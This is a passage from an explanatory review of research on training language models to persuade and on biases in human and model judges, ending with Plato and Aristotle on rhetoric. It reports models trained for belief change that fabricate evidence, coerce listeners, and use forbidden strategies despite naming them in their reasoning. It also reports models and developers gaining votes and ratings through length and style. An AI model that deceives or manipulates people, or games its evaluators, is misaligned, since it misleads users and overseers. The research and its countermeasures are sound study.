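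Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by having the same model also act as a critic and argue that the solution was wrong. If the judge gave the solution a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and fell much less afterwards. Accuracy reached 77.3% when the model was trained on the correct answers themselves.

The researchers had to limit critiques to at most 150 words, because without a limit they grew much longer and won on almost every problem. Length apparently swayed the judge so much that the critics could beat correct solutions as well as faulty ones.

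In this experiment, language models judged language models, so it does not show that people would have made the same mistakes. It does answer one objection to the reading experiment, because here nobody withheld the evidence. Developers can avoid the problem when a program can check the answers. When it can't, it matters whose ratings they use for training. Chandna and colleagues distinguish paid annotators from users who rate answers to their own questions. They accept that training on users' ratings has already produced misleading behaviour in real products. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is an example of the kind of risk they mean.

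### Training for belief change

A rater who approves an answer is at least trying to judge its quality, but a reward for changing someone's mind doesn't require anyone to judge quality. In the *Levers* study, training for persuasion with data from real people lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger loss with a simulated listener.

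They used 1,221 criminal cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, dating from 1674 to 1913. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence. A small language model plays the prosecutor and sees the list. A larger one plays a juror and does not. The prosecutor makes three speeches, and after each one the juror states the probability that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor's reward is

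juror's final probability − juror's initial probability + a small bonus for correct formatting

The fixed list makes inventions easy to find, because any specific fact that appears neither on it nor in the summary of the charge must be made up. The model that played the juror also checked the speeches for 11 "misaligned" strategies, including false information, misrepresentation of real evidence, threats and "belief coercion" (telling the juror what to believe). Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its findings on 30 transcripts, but they saw those findings before making their own judgments, which may have raised the figure.

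Wei and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, as prosecutors. They tested the models against a neutral juror, who started at a probability of 0.5, and a stubborn juror, who started at 0.1 and was told to demand strong proof.

Both prosecutors became much more persuasive over 100 training steps. With the stubborn juror, the average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. A shift of 0.86 would take a juror from 10% to about 96% sure of the defendant's guilt. Fabricated claims also rose, from about one per trial to more than six. After training, nearly every trial with the stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73% with the neutral one.

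In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor told the juror about a handwritten note and "a public-house surveillance video", neither of which was in evidence. The collection ends in 1913, before surveillance video existed. The prosecutor also said that only one of the men could enter the room where the bag was found, although the key was on the outside of the door.

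The prosecutor had been told to be honest. The juror had been told that the prosecutor might withhold some evidence but that whatever it revealed was true. A juror who believes this has no reason to question a Victorian surveillance video, and there was no defence lawyer to object. Fabrication was therefore much safer than it would be with a suspicious person who could look things up. The experiment shows what rewarding a model for changing someone's beliefs encourages when lying carries no risk. It doesn't measure how often a model would lie in ordinary use.

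After training on the courtroom trials, the models also made substantially more false claims in other tasks, where they had to persuade a buyer to view a house or a patient to change their diet.

### What earned the reward

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 simulated trials to find out which strategies were associated with success, covering 31 acceptable strategies and the 11 misaligned ones. Some cases are easier to win than others, and some instructions produce better speeches, so the researchers removed the average effect of each case and each instruction before calculating correlations. If a strong case usually left the juror at 0.8 and one speech raised that to 0.9, only the extra 0.1 was credited to that speech.

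Training most increased the use of misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information, which were also among the strategies most strongly associated with a high final probability. Logical argument was associated with success too, as was anchoring, which means giving the juror an initial piece of information as a reference point, so the prosecutor could have earned a high reward without inventing anything. But the reward didn't favour honest methods, so training could reinforce whichever methods the model found first.

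El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, report a similar pattern with simulated customers, voters and social media users. Training increased sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. It increased vote share by 4.9% and disinformation in campaign messages by 22.3%. On social media, it increased engagement by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. Deception and disinformation increased even when the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful.

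### Deception or hallucination?

Wei and colleagues call it deception when a model acting as prosecutor invents a witness and can tell that the evidence doesn't mention one, and hallucination when the model mistakes the invention for part of the record. To distinguish the two, they collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked the version of the model from each stage whether each claim was a fact about the case.

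They asked the model in two ways. In the direct version, the model saw the case and the evidence outside any trial. In the other, the judge interrupted the trial and told the model, still acting as prosecutor, to answer truthfully for the court record.

- Claims invented late in training were easier to recognise as false than claims invented early, whichever stage of the model was answering.
- Given the same claims, the model became worse at recognising them as training went on.
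- The model made more errors as prosecutor than when asked directly.

The fabrications seem to be a mixture of deception, since the model could identify some as false, and hallucination, since it accepted others as true even outside the trial. But this test contained only false claims, so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" to everything would also have made more errors, even if it could read the evidence as well as before.

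The line between the two may also be less clear than the test implies. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that reward hacking encourages language models to become indifferent to truth. On that view, a model may have no belief about the surveillance video and use the phrase because it helps its case, since training gives it no reason to check whether the phrase is accurate.

In another experiment that fits this idea, Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutors extra training in spotting fabrications, until they could do so almost perfectly. The reward still favoured misaligned strategies, and the prosecutors' use of them barely changed.

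### Which corrections worked

Wei and colleagues first added definitions of all the acceptable and forbidden strategies to the prosecutor's instructions, which reduced the number of misaligned strategies per trial by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one. Fine-tuning the models on 614 clean example trials reduced the number further. When the examples came from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, the number fell by 45.1% for the smaller model and 16.4% for the larger one.

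Most of this improvement disappeared when the models resumed training on belief shift. In some cases, the models identified the strategies the instructions forbade in their written reasoning, then used those strategies in their speeches anyway.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each kind of misaligned strategy that the auditor found in a trial. Under this rule, a prosecutor who uses false information must raise the juror's probability by more than 30 percentage points to profit from it. The best results came from combining the penalty with the written rules and the examples from GPT-5.4-mini. These are the changes after 200 steps of training with the penalty:

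| | Misaligned strategies, 4B model | Misaligned strategies, 8B model | Belief shift, 4B model | Belief shift, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and penalty | −56.7% | −55.3% | +27.3% | +26.0% |
| Rules, examples and penalty | −72.1% | −60.5% | +31.0% | +48.5% |

With the full combination, the two small models balanced persuasion and honesty comparably to GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, but lost some persuasiveness. Without the penalty, belief shift had risen by about 76% in the smaller model and 132% in the larger one.

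The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion of the facts. One reason may be that it applies only once to each kind of strategy, so a prosecutor who invents six facts in a speech receives the same penalty as one who invents a single fact. A penalty for each false claim would grow with every fabrication, though Wei and colleagues did not test one.

### Learning from persuasive text

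Developers can also train a model to persuade by having it imitate persuasive writing, without using feedback from listeners. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 835 people in the United States. Participants gave their position on ten political questions before and after reading a text about each one. Different groups read texts written by the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model at different stages of its training.

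Most of the gain in persuasiveness came from training the model to imitate a collection of persuasive arguments. This raised the average attitude change from 0.103 to 0.178 on the study's scale, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Preference optimisation then taught the model, using pairs of arguments for the same claim, to favour the one that had changed people's minds more. This raised the average only to 0.185, a further 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

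Preference optimisation may still be useful despite that result. With about 175 people in each group, a rough 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a worthwhile improvement. The preference pairs also came from the same collection that the model had just been trained to imitate, which left it little new to learn. The researchers did not preregister their analysis.

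The *Levers* study found roughly the reverse, with no detectable gain from imitation. The results may differ because imitation helps most when a model starts out as a poor persuader. The model in the later study initially moved opinions only slightly more than a neutral text did. Dalmiere and colleagues measured only attitudes, so their results don't show whether the more persuasive texts were less accurate.

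### Rewarding every turn

A reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which remark made the difference. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, tried to solve this by measuring a simulated listener's opinion after every turn. Their method, PROBE-RPO, makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the listener three yes-or-no questions: whether the persuader has understood its worries, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener is more open to the proposal than before.

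For each question, the system subtracts the probability that the listener answers "no" from the probability that it answers "yes". The average over the three questions is the listener's belief B, and the reward for turn t is

(Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.3 to 0.6 on all three questions, B rises from −0.4 to 0.2 and the persuader receives a reward of 0.3. It receives another reward at the end, based on the listener's decision and a judge's score for its strategy.

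Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on 120 scenarios about topics such as health, money and work. The listener fully accepted the proposal in 52.5% of them, compared with 35.8% for the same model trained only on the final reward and 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model without special training. Most of the gain over final-reward training came from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision.

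A model trained only on the reward for each turn won full acceptance only 19.2% of the time, because listeners became more open without committing themselves. Human participants showed a similar gap between attitudes and actions in the petition experiments.

The decision and the three questions depend only on how the listener responds, so a false reassurance scores as high as a true one if it works equally well. The study shows that a small model can be trained to persuade, but it does not measure whether that training makes the model less accurate.

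### How far simulated listeners stand for people

Wei and colleagues' stubborn juror moved by 86 points on a 100-point scale. In the *Levers* experiments, the conversations selected as most persuasive moved real people by about 16 points. The tasks differ, but a gap this large is a reason to ask what a model learns when its only audience is other models.

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) made the comparison for each person individually in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, showed them three Reddit comments on each, and asked for their views again. Six language models then simulated every participant from that person's initial opinion, demographic details and personality scores.

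On average, five of the six models showed no clear bias towards one side, but they were wrong about how opinions change. They made small adjustments more often than people, who more often kept their original view but moved further when they did change it. The models also failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. None of them could predict a person's final opinion without that person's real starting opinion.

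*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* used pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Only one reply in each pair had succeeded. Eight models judged whether each reply would have worked. The best, GPT-5.5, matched the real outcome 58.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three quarters of the replies that had failed with people, while GLM-4.7 rejected most of those that had succeeded.

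Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because people differ about what convinces them and no simulation could predict every individual reaction. Pohl and colleagues found that their participants disagreed with each other about the comments more than the models did. But the models on the Reddit task also agreed with one another much more than with people, so they seem to share preferences that people lack. They favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post, whereas replies with new material persuaded people more often. Assertive wording made replies slightly more persuasive to people but had no measurable effect on the models' judgements.

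A persuader trained on simulated listeners may learn some tactics that work on people and some that work only on models. Liu and colleagues' persuader learned to open with questions about the listener's concerns in about 80% of first turns. Deep canvassing, which starts in much the same way, did poorly with real people in the *Levers* experiments. Both results may be right, because changing a political opinion is different from influencing a personal decision. But the simulated listeners also followed rules that the researchers had written, such as becoming immune to a strategy that the persuader used more than twice without progress, so the persuader was partly learning those rules.

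The persuader's results varied even between simulated listeners. It won full acceptance from GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% of conversations and from Claude Haiku 4.5 in 45%. Liu and colleagues leave open whether its skill would transfer to people, and Wei and colleagues note that their simulated jurors may not respond as real ones would.

### What developers' rules say

Developers publish rules against much of what the trained prosecutors did. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, allows Claude to influence people through evidence, demonstrations and sound argument. It permits appeals to emotion or self-interest only when they are accurate and relevant, and forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone, something has probably gone wrong. It does not count a persuasive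 essay requested by a user as a lie, because both sides know that Claude is not sincerely asserting its own view.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public description of how its models should behave, says that an assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. It counts psychological manipulation and concealing relevant facts as steering. It allows general political persuasion on request, but not material that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group.

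Both documents would rule out an invented surveillance video, but they are harder to turn into a reward. Wei and colleagues include time pressure, creating a sense of scarcity, and exploiting confirmation bias among their acceptable strategies. A model could use all three without penalty in their experiment and still break Anthropic's rule against exploiting biases.

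## Do leaderboards and automatic judges reward style over substance?

Developers compare finished models much as they train them, by asking people or other models which of two answers is better. The best-known public comparison is the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types a question, two models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for one or calls a tie. The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

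A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The arena therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model, the formula that RLHF uses to turn people's choices into reward scores. The difference is that each model has one strength, whereas in RLHF each answer has its own score. With a term for style, the formula is:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + γ·(z_A − z_B))

- θ_A and θ_B are the strengths of the two models.
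- z_A and z_B describe the style of their answers, such as the length and the number of bold phrases.
- γ holds a weight for each style feature, which the fit estimates from the votes.
- σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) turns the total into a probability.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the style weights that Arena published in 2024. The weight for length was 0.249 per standard deviation, about eight times the next largest. If two models are equally strong but one writes answers that are one standard deviation longer, that model will win σ(0.249), or 56%, of the votes. Because of those wins, a fit without the style term would rate the wordier model 43 points higher on the usual scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

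With the style term, the leaderboard's fit attributes wins that come from longer answers to length rather than to the model's strength. It can separate the two because each model's answers vary in length, so votes on its longer and shorter answers show how much length helps.

### What style control leaves in

The arena's operators introduced style control after GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, unexpectedly ranked near the top in 2024. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* attributes this partly to the model's use of lists and line breaks, and partly to a rival, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refusing too many requests. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the group that ran the arena, reported that the ranking changed once the formula accounted for length and formatting. Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025.

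The standard version of style control adjusts only for length, headers, list items and bold text. Anything else that pleases voters still counts towards a model's strength. The warm answer to the parent with the coughing baby began "You are doing everything right", which adds five words and no formatting, so style control would hardly correct for it. The same is true of a confident tone or a passing reference to a medical journal.

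LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the leaderboard's style adjustment to tone. The operators had noticed that newer models were more emotionally expressive, so they added controls for the number of emoji and for sentiment, rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. But LMArena warns that a positive tone may go with better answers, in which case the adjustment would remove some credit for quality. The scale also can't distinguish flattery from deserved praise.

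Huang and colleagues studied what happens when developers use arena votes as feedback. Ten AI agents each turned the same base model into an assistant, and visitors compared these assistants with one another and with one that NVIDIA had made from the same model. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. NVIDIA's assistant led the best agent-made assistant by 21 points before style control and by one point after it. The votes also reflected ability, since ratings correlated with progress on benchmarks (0.73).

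Each agent then received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models gained on NVIDIA's in the style-controlled ratings, but benchmark results barely changed, and the two changes were unrelated (correlation −0.19). The model with the largest gain had increased its typical answer from 61 to 508 tokens. Style control adjusts for length using the same weight for every model, so it may not have fully corrected for this increase. Some of the gain was probably a real improvement, since 61-token answers may have been too short to help anyone.

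### Votes in a French arena

The French government runs an arena called Compar:IA. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 of its votes on 116 models in *What Wins a Vote?*. When they considered bold text alone, an answer with one standard deviation more of it had 27% higher odds of winning. The figure fell to 19% when they also accounted for headers, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11% when they added length, vocabulary and other features of the language. Answers with a lot of bold text tend to have the other features too, so the figure for any feature considered alone partly reflects the others.

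A 19% increase in the odds turns an even contest into about 54 to 46, a small advantage in one vote that can still matter in a ranking. Ratings before and after controlling for formatting correlated at 0.985, yet 75% of the models' ratings changed significantly. With so many votes, even small changes are detectable, and a small change can move a model many places when its neighbours have similar ratings. For example, Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th.

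Zilinskas and colleagues compared the original and adjusted rankings with seven capability benchmarks and found no sign that the adjusted ranking is a better guide to ability. For the 38 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability, the correlation was 0.717 with the original ratings and 0.703 with the adjusted ones. The adjustment slightly lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

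One explanation is that good models also tend to organise their answers well. Models that used more formatting had higher ratings to begin with (a correlation of 0.60), and removing the effect of formatting may remove credit that some of them deserved. The voting data are not enough to settle this, because formatting was not randomly assigned. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings so readers can see how much a model's position depends on presentation.

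The advantage of bold text was also smaller in longer conversations. In the analysis of formatting alone, bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after one question, but only 7% higher odds when they voted after several. Perhaps visual cues matter less to people who have seen more of what a model can do. But users chose whether to continue, so those who did may have had different questions or tastes.

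### Private tests and Llama 4

A developer can also raise its rating by choosing which version of a model to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the arena let some companies privately test several unnamed versions and publish only the best result. They identified 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

This is best-of-N selection, with voters in place of the reward model. Every rating contains some random error, and the highest of several ratings has probably been raised by it. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. The gap is well within the margin of error, but a company that could discard the lower score would still rank above those four models.

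The bias grows with the number of attempts. If a company submitted 27 identical copies of a model and each rating had a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high. When the versions differ, choosing the top-rated one also selects for whatever voters like, including any style that the leaderboard does not control for.

Companies with more models in the arena also collect more of its questions, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test that resembles the arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Training on questions that people really ask is legitimate, but in this case it had limited benefit on other tasks.

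Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, which competes in the arena. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes some of their figures. It puts the share of open models at 40.9%, not 8.8%, saying the researchers left out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights are public. LMArena's *The first Chatbot Arena Leaderboard (May 2023)* (2025) reports more than 300 pre-release evaluations and presents them as a benefit to the community, which gets early access to new models.

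The dispute over Llama 4 arose because the version of Maverick that voters saw in the arena was not the one Meta released to the public. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the operators described the arena version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of its head-to-head results, promised to add the public version to the leaderboard and changed their rules. The original rating did measure what voters liked, but it was little help in judging the model people could download.

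### Language models as judges

Collecting votes takes time and money, so developers often ask a language model to judge which answer is better. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 such judges, including seven reward models, with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench.

They started with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one answer. To test for a bias toward assertiveness, they had a language model rewrite the worse answer to sound more certain and the better one to sound less certain, changing as little else as possible. A stronger model then checked the new pairs, and the researchers discarded any in which the better answer no longer seemed better. They used similar rewrites for appeals to authority, emotional tone and other superficial features, and tested for some other biases by changing the order or surroundings of the answers. The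 table gives the percentage of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong after these changes.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Qwen3-8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 66.0 | 41.2 | 11.2 |
| Attractive formatting | 41.1 | 22.4 | 22.1 |
| Agreement or flattery | 39.7 | 26.9 | 8.1 |
| Assertiveness | 35.3 | 17.7 | 5.9 |
| Appeal to authority | 28.2 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| Emotional tone | 22.3 | 10.6 | 5.5 |
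| All 12 biases | 35.2 | 22.2 | 10.2 |

Across the 18 judges, the overall figure ranged from 10.2% to 42.4%. These percentages overstate the bias of the better judges, because a judge may also change its verdict for no particular reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong verdicts to correct ones, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 118 wrong verdicts to correct ones, and its accuracy fell from 69.1% to 47.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

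A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers does not reliably predict how well it resists such cues. Two of the reward models were about 83% accurate before the changes, but one then lost 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the other lost 23.3%. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the stronger ones were already much harder to mislead than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

JudgeBiasBench tests whether a judge picks the better answer, but not whether people would have resisted the same cues. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares six model judges with human voters on up to 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena. It assumes that a judge's score for an answer equals the human score, rescaled, plus a contribution from features such as length. If a feature's contribution is zero, the judge gives that feature the same weight as people do.

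All six judges gave less weight than people did to length and to engaging, creative writing, and more weight to bold text. A judge can therefore give length too much weight and still give it less than people do. Removing a judge's preference for length may make its verdicts more accurate but less like those of human voters. The researchers found no significant differences between people and models on technical questions, though they had fewer of those questions to analyse.

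Reward models can score a longer answer higher even when people prefer a shorter one. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on arena votes where people had chosen the shorter answer and it was no more heavily formatted than the alternative. The models' choices matched people's only 20% to 51% of the time.

### Model judges and skilled advocates

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how language models weigh opposing legal arguments. They chose 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented, so competent lawyers could reasonably disagree about the answer. Four language models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 models or model configurations decided the cases.

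Each advocate argued both sides of every case equally often on average. If the quality of the argument made no difference, each would win half the time. Suttle and Lillis therefore measured persuadability for a pair of advocates as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won against the other and n is the number of contests between them. An advocate that wins 75 contests out of 100 gives a score of 0.25.

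On average, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the pair was most unequal, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time. Some of this advantage is desirable, because a judge should respond to a good argument. It would be worrying if the stronger advocate won through better prose alone.

Suttle and Lillis tried to separate legal content from rhetorical form by giving the advocates a summary of the arguments lawyers had made in the real case. The summary should help a weak advocate catch up if it loses because it misses important points, but should make little difference if it loses because it writes less convincingly.

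With the summaries, stronger advocates had a smaller advantage for 14 of the 20 judges, but the differences were slight and none was statistically significant. In a more direct test, a model with the summary argued against the same model without it. The version with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates from 51% to 68%. The summary helped GPT-4o, the weakest advocate, more than GPT-5.1, the strongest. Content therefore matters to some extent. It's harder to say how much of the stronger advocates' remaining advantage is mere style, since they may also choose and connect the same points more logically.

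Comparing the model judges with human readers gives slightly more reason for concern. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side, and picked the argument more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest, so the model judges may respond to something the graduates did not value. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, barely more than chance, so their choices are not a firm standard for checking the model judges.

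The number of arguments had no consistent effect. In 55% to 59% of cases, four Qwen judges chose the advocate who made more arguments. Gemini 3 Pro more often chose the one who made fewer. In the experiments on political persuasion, by contrast, people were more persuaded when a model made more claims.

The order of the arguments is legally irrelevant, but reversing it changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts. The 58% came from GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, which was also the judge least affected by the advocates' skill. Its verdicts were probably close to random. A judge that seems hard to persuade may therefore just be unable to tell a strong argument from a weak one.

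### Style that people want

Voters may have good reasons to care about style. Someone who asks for a wedding speech, for example, mostly wants style. LMSYS defended its arena by arguing that for people, "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". Zilinskas and colleagues cite an analysis of 103 studies of learning, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply the material. A voter who prefers a well-organised answer may therefore be choosing the one that would teach them more.

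This defence works as long as people treat an arena rating as a measure of preference, but not when a company cites the rating as evidence that its model is more accurate or more intelligent. Style control doesn't solve that problem, because it estimates which model people would prefer if the answers had the same length and formatting, and people can still prefer a wrong answer.

Tests with checked answers measure correctness directly. When a program checks a sum or runs code, the result doesn't depend on how politely the model presents its answer. *Style Outweighs Substance* compares the preferences of model judges with results on SOS-Bench, a large collection of more concrete tests, and finds no correlation between them. But tests with checked answers leave out many questions people ask, including most requests for advice, and they don't measure whether a reader could follow the answer.

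Researchers can also study those questions with controlled rewrites, which keep an answer's content and change its style, or keep the style and introduce an error. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji used deliberately flawed answers and found that raters preferred ones with factual errors to ones that were too short or ungrammatical. An arena could add or remove formatting at random to measure how much it affects votes.

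Arenas can also give voters more detailed instructions. In *SocialArena* (2026), which compares models at role-play, raters followed detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. The longer answer won 51% of the time, compared with 72% in Huang and colleagues' arena. However, the answers in *SocialArena* were short and similar in length, so the criteria may explain only part of the difference.

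A controlled test of the question about the baby's cough would need four answers: the correct advice and the false reassurance, each in a warm and a plain version. If parents prefer the warm version of the correct advice to the plain one, they lose no accuracy. If they also prefer the warm false answer to the plain correct one, they do lose accuracy, but tone may not be the reason, because "an ordinary cold and nothing more" is also better news. Comparing the two plain answers would show how much of the false answer's appeal comes from the news alone.

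## What did the ancient theorists say about persuasion without knowledge, and does it fit language models?

About 2,400 years ago, Plato described a similar contest in *Gorgias*. A cook and a doctor compete before a jury of children to show which of them knows more about good food. Plato thought the doctor would starve (464d–e in the standard page numbering). The cook stands for speakers who know how to please an audience without knowing what is good for it.

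The sophists travelled and taught public speaking to upper-class men for a fee. Their skill was in demand in Athens because, as McCarron explains in a lecture on Plato, the parties to a lawsuit presented their own cases and free men took turns in government. Gorgias was among the best-known sophists. In Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, he answers questions from Socrates, Plato's teacher.

### Belief without knowledge

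Gorgias defines rhetoric as the art of persuading courts and assemblies about what is just and unjust (454b). Socrates has already pointed out that a mathematician who teaches people about numbers persuades them too, so he asks what kind of persuasion rhetoric produces. The argument runs as follows (454c–455a):

1. Beliefs can be true or false, but there is no false knowledge, so believing something is different from knowing it.
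2. Persuasion can lead to either. One kind gives people knowledge, and another gives them belief without knowledge.
3. Rhetoric in the courts gives only belief, since no one could teach so large a crowd about such important matters in a short time.

Gorgias boasts that a good speaker would beat a doctor in an election for city physician (456b–c). Socrates replies that this could happen only if the voters knew no medicine. He concludes that the speaker needs only a way to make ignorant people think he knows more than the experts, and doesn't need the truth about medicine or any other subject (459a–c).

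The comparison with cookery comes in a reply to Polus, a younger teacher of rhetoric. Socrates lists four arts that aim at people's good and pairs each with an imitation that aims at their pleasure (464b–465c):

| Concerned with | Art | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| The body | Gymnastics | Cosmetics |
| The body | Medicine | Cookery |
| The soul | Legislation | Sophistry |
| The soul | Justice | Rhetoric |

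He calls the imitations flattery and objects to them on two grounds. They aim at pleasure with no thought for what is best, and they are knacks instead of arts, because the people who practise them cannot explain why they work (465a). These objections are separate, since a confectioner who understood chemistry could explain his results and still make sweets that damage his customers' teeth.

Plato gives Gorgias two good replies. Gorgias argues that a rhetoric teacher is not to blame when a student misuses rhetoric, just as a boxing teacher is not to blame when a trained boxer hits his father (456d–457c). He also says he persuaded patients to accept treatment they had refused when his brother, a doctor, recommended it (456b). Gorgias had no medical knowledge, and his persuasion was good for the patients only because a doctor had already chosen the treatment.

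Later in the dialogue, Socrates allows for a true rhetoric that improves citizens (503a–b, 504d). Renaud, in *Dialectic as True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias*, counts this among the dialogue's apparent contradictions and notes that true rhetoric looks much like Socrates' own habit of questioning and refuting people.

### A rhetoric that knows its subject

In *Phaedrus*, Plato works out what a respectable rhetoric would require. Phaedrus has heard that persuasion depends on what seems true to the audience rather than on what is true (260a). Socrates asks him to imagine that neither of them knows what a horse is, but that Phaedrus thinks it is the tame animal with the longest ears. Socrates might well then persuade him to ride a donkey into battle by praising it as a fine mount for war (260b–c).

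A defender of rhetoric could answer that she tells her pupils to learn the truth first, and that knowledge alone won't persuade anyone (260d). Plato partly accepts this but sets two demanding conditions.

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates argues that a speaker must know his subject, even if he wants to deceive. Deception works best by small steps, each close to the one before, and a speaker cannot judge how closely something resembles a truth he doesn't know (261e–262c). He must also know his audience. A man who can make people vomit with drugs is not a doctor unless he knows whom to treat, when, and with what dose (268). Likewise, a speaker has to learn what kinds of people there are and which speeches persuade each kind, and then recognise which kind he is addressing (270–272).

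Experiments with language models give these conditions limited support. Wei and colleagues trained prosecutors that cited a surveillance video in an Old Bailey trial. This was not a small step, but it succeeded because the simulated juror trusted the prosecutors and could not check. In the *Levers* experiments, personal information about the hearer made models only slightly more persuasive, a smaller effect than Plato would have expected.

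### Aristotle's defence

Plato's student Aristotle defined rhetoric as the ability to see "the available means of persuasion" in any given case (1355b). On this definition, a speaker can practise the art well and still lose, just as a doctor can give excellent treatment to a patient who will never recover. Aristotle also separated the art from the speaker's motives, writing that moral purpose, not ability, makes someone a sophist.

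In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle criticised earlier handbooks for concentrating on pity and anger. He thought swaying a judge that way was like warping a carpenter's rule before using it (1354a). He still included the audience's emotions among his three means of persuasion, along with character and argument (1356a). But he treated argument as central, and scholars have come to see how much of his account draws on his logic, ethics and psychology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

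Aristotle's main form of argument is the enthymeme, a deduction that leaves out what the audience can supply. To show that Dorieus won a crown, a speaker only has to say that he won at the Olympic games, because everyone knows the prize is a crown (1357a). Short arguments suit listeners who cannot follow a long chain of reasoning, but they also make a weak step easier to overlook.

The warm answer to the parent of the coughing baby is an enthymeme. It states that a baby who eats well and has no fever has an ordinary cold, and the parent fills in the rest of the argument. Aristotle distinguished signs that prove something from signs that only suggest it. A fever proves that a man is ill, but fast breathing does not prove that he has a fever, since it may have another cause (1357b). A good appetite and a normal temperature only suggest a cold, but the warm answer presents them as proof.

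Aristotle gave several reasons for studying rhetoric (1355a–b). Some audiences will not learn even from a speaker with exact knowledge. Practice in arguing both sides helps a person see the facts and answer unfair arguments. People can misuse rhetoric, but they can also misuse strength, health and wealth. His boldest reason is that true and just things naturally tend to prevail because they are easier to prove and believe, so if a court decides wrongly, the speakers on the right side must have argued badly.

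The quiz that Schoenegger and colleagues ran allows a rough test of this. Claude roughly doubled the odds that people chose whichever answer it supported. People who took the quiz alone chose the right answer 70.2% of the time, or odds of 2.4 to 1, and the odds rose to 4.7 to 1 when Claude argued for that answer. The odds of choosing the wrong answer were 0.42 to 1 for people working alone and 0.84 to 1 when Claude argued for it.

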